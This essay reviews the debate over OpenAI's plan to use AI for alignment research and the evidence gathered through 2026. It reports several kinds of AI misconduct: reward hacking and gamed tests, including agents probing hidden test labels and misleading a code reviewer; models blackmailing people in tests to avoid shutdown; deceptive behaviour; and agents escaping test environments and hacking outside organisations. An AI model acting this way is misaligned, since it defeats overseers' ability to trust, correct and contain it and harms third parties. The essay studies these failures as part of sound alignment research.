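Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak scores and clearly beat formulas in which the gain grows with M or its square root. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a formula using log M without the square root did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The rule describes only the best achievable result, so it doesn't replace the 2022 formulas for the decline past the peak. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human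 judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the judges are wrong

In all these experiments, the gold model's score is correct by definition. Human labels, however, can differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues said this second source of overoptimization was the main thing their setup left out. They cited an earlier experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand on camera to train it to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A larger reward model with more data would only have learned the judges' mistake more accurately.

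Wentworth used the same example to make a general objection. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022), he wrote that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thought humanity would probably survive if this worked for AI alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. He argued that RLHF causes such failures because it removes the problems people notice and favors behavior whose problems they overlook. He compared it to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn to let the software fail silently.

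He was not satisfied with OpenAI's planned remedy of using AI to point out flaws. He imagined a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right, and hearing them debate won't help him much.

A commenter objected that Wentworth had treated iteration as either working or failing, and argued that if it works to varying degrees, RLHF might improve it enough to change the outcome. Wentworth answered that companies would train away visible problems even without help from alignment researchers, and that he was almost certain iteration would fail for AGI. A December 2022 essay, *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, replied that there may be no good alternative to iteration, since errors build up in any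 long chain of reasoning that experiments don't correct.

Leike took a similar view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He expected models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, and agreed that no measure can withstand unlimited optimization. But he argued that a measure can be useful for a while before researchers need a better one, and that human preferences had already guided many improvements to InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The 2022 laws partly support him, because optimization in those experiments brought real gains before it did harm. But researchers can't use the laws to find where the gains peak if the judges are mistaken, because the decline wouldn't show up in the judges' ratings.

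### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A model trained with a perfect reward could still be inner misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike described a 2021 experiment by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded a model for reaching a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training, so the reward, though correct, fit the goals of reaching gems and reaching yellow objects equally well. When the researchers later offered the model a choice between a red gem and a yellow star, it consistently went to the star.

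In December 2022, Leike replied that developers might handle this with simple techniques. If they have a reward function they can trust in the new situation, they can notice the wrong behavior and retrain the model there. In the maze, they would reward it for choosing red gems. This requires reliable evaluation, a way to detect that conditions have changed and, where mistakes would be serious, a way to keep the model out of dangerous situations until they have retrained it. He added that developers should never stop evaluating a model after release, and that he had not yet seen a convincing case of inner misalignment emerging in a language model.

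The reply depends on the reward remaining trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions, where Gao and colleagues' proxies went wrong. Leike recognized the danger and said that developers would have to update a learned reward model quickly enough to keep up. A harder case is a model that behaves well to deceive its developers, who would then see nothing to correct. Wentworth had listed this among the ways iteration fails.

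### The record in 2025

In 2025 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and some models learned to exploit their rewards. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this often. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Most of these early models would also blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had the highest deception rates yet, but Anthropic removed most of the deception before release.

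Leike had been worried enough to write an internal memo, but later models improved. Anthropic's main measure was automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the result. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. To reduce "agentic misalignment", such as the blackmail, Anthropic added some example responses, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike reported that the rate of agentic misalignment was "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 on.

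These results count against the strongest form of Wentworth's objection, since developers did see serious problems and reduce them. They are weaker evidence that no hidden problems remain. Anthropic used the audits to guide its fixes as well as to measure them, so Goodhart's law applies to the audits too. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Leike said Anthropic had examined this by looking inside its models and judged the effect minor compared with the overall improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious of being tested, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. He could not vouch for other companies' models.

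Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, likewise wrote in late 2025 that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike agreed that the problem was unsolved for models whose work people can no longer understand. Researchers could still read what 2025's models wrote and check whether a better score meant better behavior. Without that check, he wrote, they would be improving a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

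## Can AI systems be trusted with the alignment research?

The third pillar of OpenAI's plan was to have AI systems do most of the alignment research. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger published a challenge on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the plan, which they described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They argued that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. They urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, although Yudkowsky suspected that neither had one. They also asked readers to critique OpenAI's plan before the two of them published their own critiques. When a commenter asked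 for MIRI's plan for solving alignment, a staff member replied that it did not currently have one.

Leike welcomed the critiques and replied with his December essay, which he did not expect to persuade most readers of the forum. He had some support there. The first commenter on his March essay had said that building weak AI systems to help with alignment was extremely important, but had also warned that delegating the work could fail in many ways.

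In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a larger project, the Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike continued the work at Anthropic.

### Is a useful model already too dangerous?

OpenAI had listed this possibility among the plan's limitations. Wentworth responded to the third pillar with an essay called "Godzilla Strategies", whose title refers to fighting one monster with another. Researchers at MIRI had a more specific argument, which Leike summarized in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. They believed that good alignment research requires strong planning, the ability to find creative ways to reach a goal. Capable AI systems would plan this way, possibly to seek power, and a researcher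 who couldn't do the same would miss important parts of how they behave. A model that could plan well enough to help would therefore be dangerous itself.

Leike replied that much weaker systems could clearly help with his team's kind of research. One example was a program that proves mathematical theorems, which nobody has to trust because a separate program can check each proof. The August plan had noted that a research assistant would not need unrestricted internet access, and Leike added that it could also do without a persistent memory or detailed knowledge of biology. These limits would not contain a very capable system trying to escape, but they would increase the margin of safety for a while. He also acknowledged that a misaligned assistant could gain power through its research, which would shape the next generation of AI, so people would have to examine its work especially closely.

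A longer critique, *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* (December 2022), accepted that a theorem prover would be safe and useful, but argued that people would still have to find a promising line of research and turn it into precise mathematical statements. Identifying new problems or inventing new methods might require AI systems whose safety nobody can guarantee. The critic also expected companies to turn language models into agents, because agents are more useful.

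Companies did so, and some of the agents caused serious security incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also broke out of a test environment and hacked into outside organizations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

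None of this was a catastrophe. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. Models could therefore do useful research before they became too dangerous to run, which counts against the strongest form of the objection. The evidence that they could do the original, conceptual work MIRI had in mind is weaker, because people still did most of the planning in 2026.

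### Would AI speed up the rest of the field just as much?

Leike had acknowledged in March that an automated alignment researcher could also speed up work on making AI more capable. In December he argued that automation would at least make it easier to shift resources, because a company could move computer chips between the two kinds of research. If his team's alignment methods proved inadequate, it could ask for more computing power, which he thought would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

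Leike also hoped to favor tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as clarifying the field's basic concepts and choosing better projects. But choosing projects was the task he least wanted to give to a model he did not fully trust. Another possible reason for optimism was that progress in AI had come mostly from computing power. The amount used had doubled about every 3.4 months, while research had doubled efficiency about every 16 months. Leike gave this little weight because the trend might not last.

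*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* replies that OpenAI would still have to ask people to stop capabilities research. It estimates that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and a tool that tripled everyone's productivity might preserve that balance. A company that held back would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. Alignment could even become an argument for going faster. If a model doubled the speed of alignment research, someone would propose a slightly larger model to make it ten times as fast. Capabilities research might also be easier to automate, since it has clearer benchmarks and more easily verified progress.

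OpenAI's 2026 report gives some evidence on both sides. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, the kind of shift Leike had expected. In August, OpenAI put further security restrictions on Astra, and computing power for those models fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for computing power when new controls block one. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow the company's research overall.

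In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wrote that it could not assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities.

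METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress directly at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

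The only indication for alignment research is a rougher one, an informal poll from around November 2025 that Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll and METR's estimate measure different things at different times, and neither shows that AI was helping alignment research more than it helped the rest of the field.

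### How would OpenAI know the plan was failing?

A commenter on Bensinger's challenge complained that OpenAI's plan named no signs that would show it was failing. The plan assumed, for example, that dangerous problems would come with clear warning and enough time to fix them. The commenter wanted OpenAI to state such assumptions openly, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure that would force it to change course. OpenAI had also called interpretability important, but the commenter could not see which part of the plan would fail without it.

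Leike's December essay partly answered this with a list of measures his team could track, including how hard testers had to work to make a model behave unsafely and how useful researchers found its help. He said these measures could not track progress all the way to a permanent solution. *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* doubted that such measures would detect a model with a reason to deceive its developers. It also said the plan did not explain how OpenAI would decide when it was safe to build a more powerful assistant.

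By 2026 Anthropic had published a threshold for one related danger. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) contrasted this with the company's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expectations for future models rather than observed progress. METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold. Publishing a threshold lets outsiders challenge a company's judgment, but this one detects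 rapid progress rather than alignment failures.

### Can people recognize good alignment research?

Commenters on Leike's March essay had argued that if a model searches for proposals that impress reviewers, it will also find proposals that fool them. Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably tell good proposals from misleading ones, but hoped that reviewers with AI assistants could. In December he gave more examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Sports fans can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also gave counterexamples. Shoppers can't easily tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and it is easier to write your own signature than to check whether someone else has forged it.

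Leike's closest comparison to alignment research was an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on which papers deserved a special presentation.

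These figures are less impressive than they look, because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of them. Two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of papers, including those both reject. If they agree on 77%, the second committee still rejects 46% of the papers the first accepts. The 94% may be no better than chance. If it includes papers neither committee selected, two committees that each selected 3% at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

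Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Leike claimed that the experiment supported his principle only for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, and noted that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the code. If code is too risky to run before review, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

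### Nine agents and a problem with a score

One way to avoid the difficulty is to give AI systems problems whose results a computer can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, reported an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

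The weak teacher labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong student learns from the labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

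The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. Requiring them to follow a fixed sequence of research steps also made them less effective.

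The comparison favors the agents because they had more working hours than the two people and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some of their gain may therefore come from selecting methods that happened to suit the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports further tests of the two best methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where its score was still about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

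The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's initial guesses. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. The initial guesses were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers asked for them in too simple a way.

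The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Fixing one loophole led the agents to find others. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and the researchers found the honest methods much quicker to understand and verify than to invent. This supports Leike's principle for research that has a reliable score. But the loopholes show that someone has to design the score well, and Wen and colleagues expected designing scores to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

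### Ten known alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, covered ten problems closer to those of real products, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five public tests. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers rejected any that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

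The combined score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. By this measure, the best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting flawed rewards) of the gap to a perfect score. Results for all ten problems also improved on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better in almost every case.

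For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

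The agents had few of the limits Leike had suggested in 2022. They searched the web, ran code and kept notes between sessions, but the researchers kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach and had another copy of Claude approve each method's code. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The check relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

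The last test came closest to the original plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, it was optimizing the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. The result is still better than April's, when the agents' method brought no clear gain on a production model.

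### Research without a reliable score

Both experiments dealt with problems that researchers already knew how to measure. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people misjudge the work and miss the AI's errors.

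Leike had described this weakness in January 2026. He thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight", since Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of model transcripts. Claude had also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. But Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and had made little progress. Leike did not know why, but his best guess was that the tasks for which his team had reliable labels did not benefit from extra reasoning, so the team's methods could not help much.

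Automated alignment research is itself such a task, but Leike did not think this had to stop the plan. He argued that researchers could measure progress in many areas, and in others could write scoring rules and revise them as models found loopholes. Models could make up for poor judgment about what to study by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. Human researchers would still understand the work of a roughly human-level system, because it would be in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, he argued, such a system could too.

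A comment under his essay questioned whether repetition would catch the important mistakes. Human research groups work independently and make different errors, so they can correct one another. Copies of one model are likely to share the same errors of judgment. Those errors would affect what the model plots and which results it reports, as well as its choice of research topic. People would therefore have to check decisions throughout the research, even in work that seems to have a clear answer.
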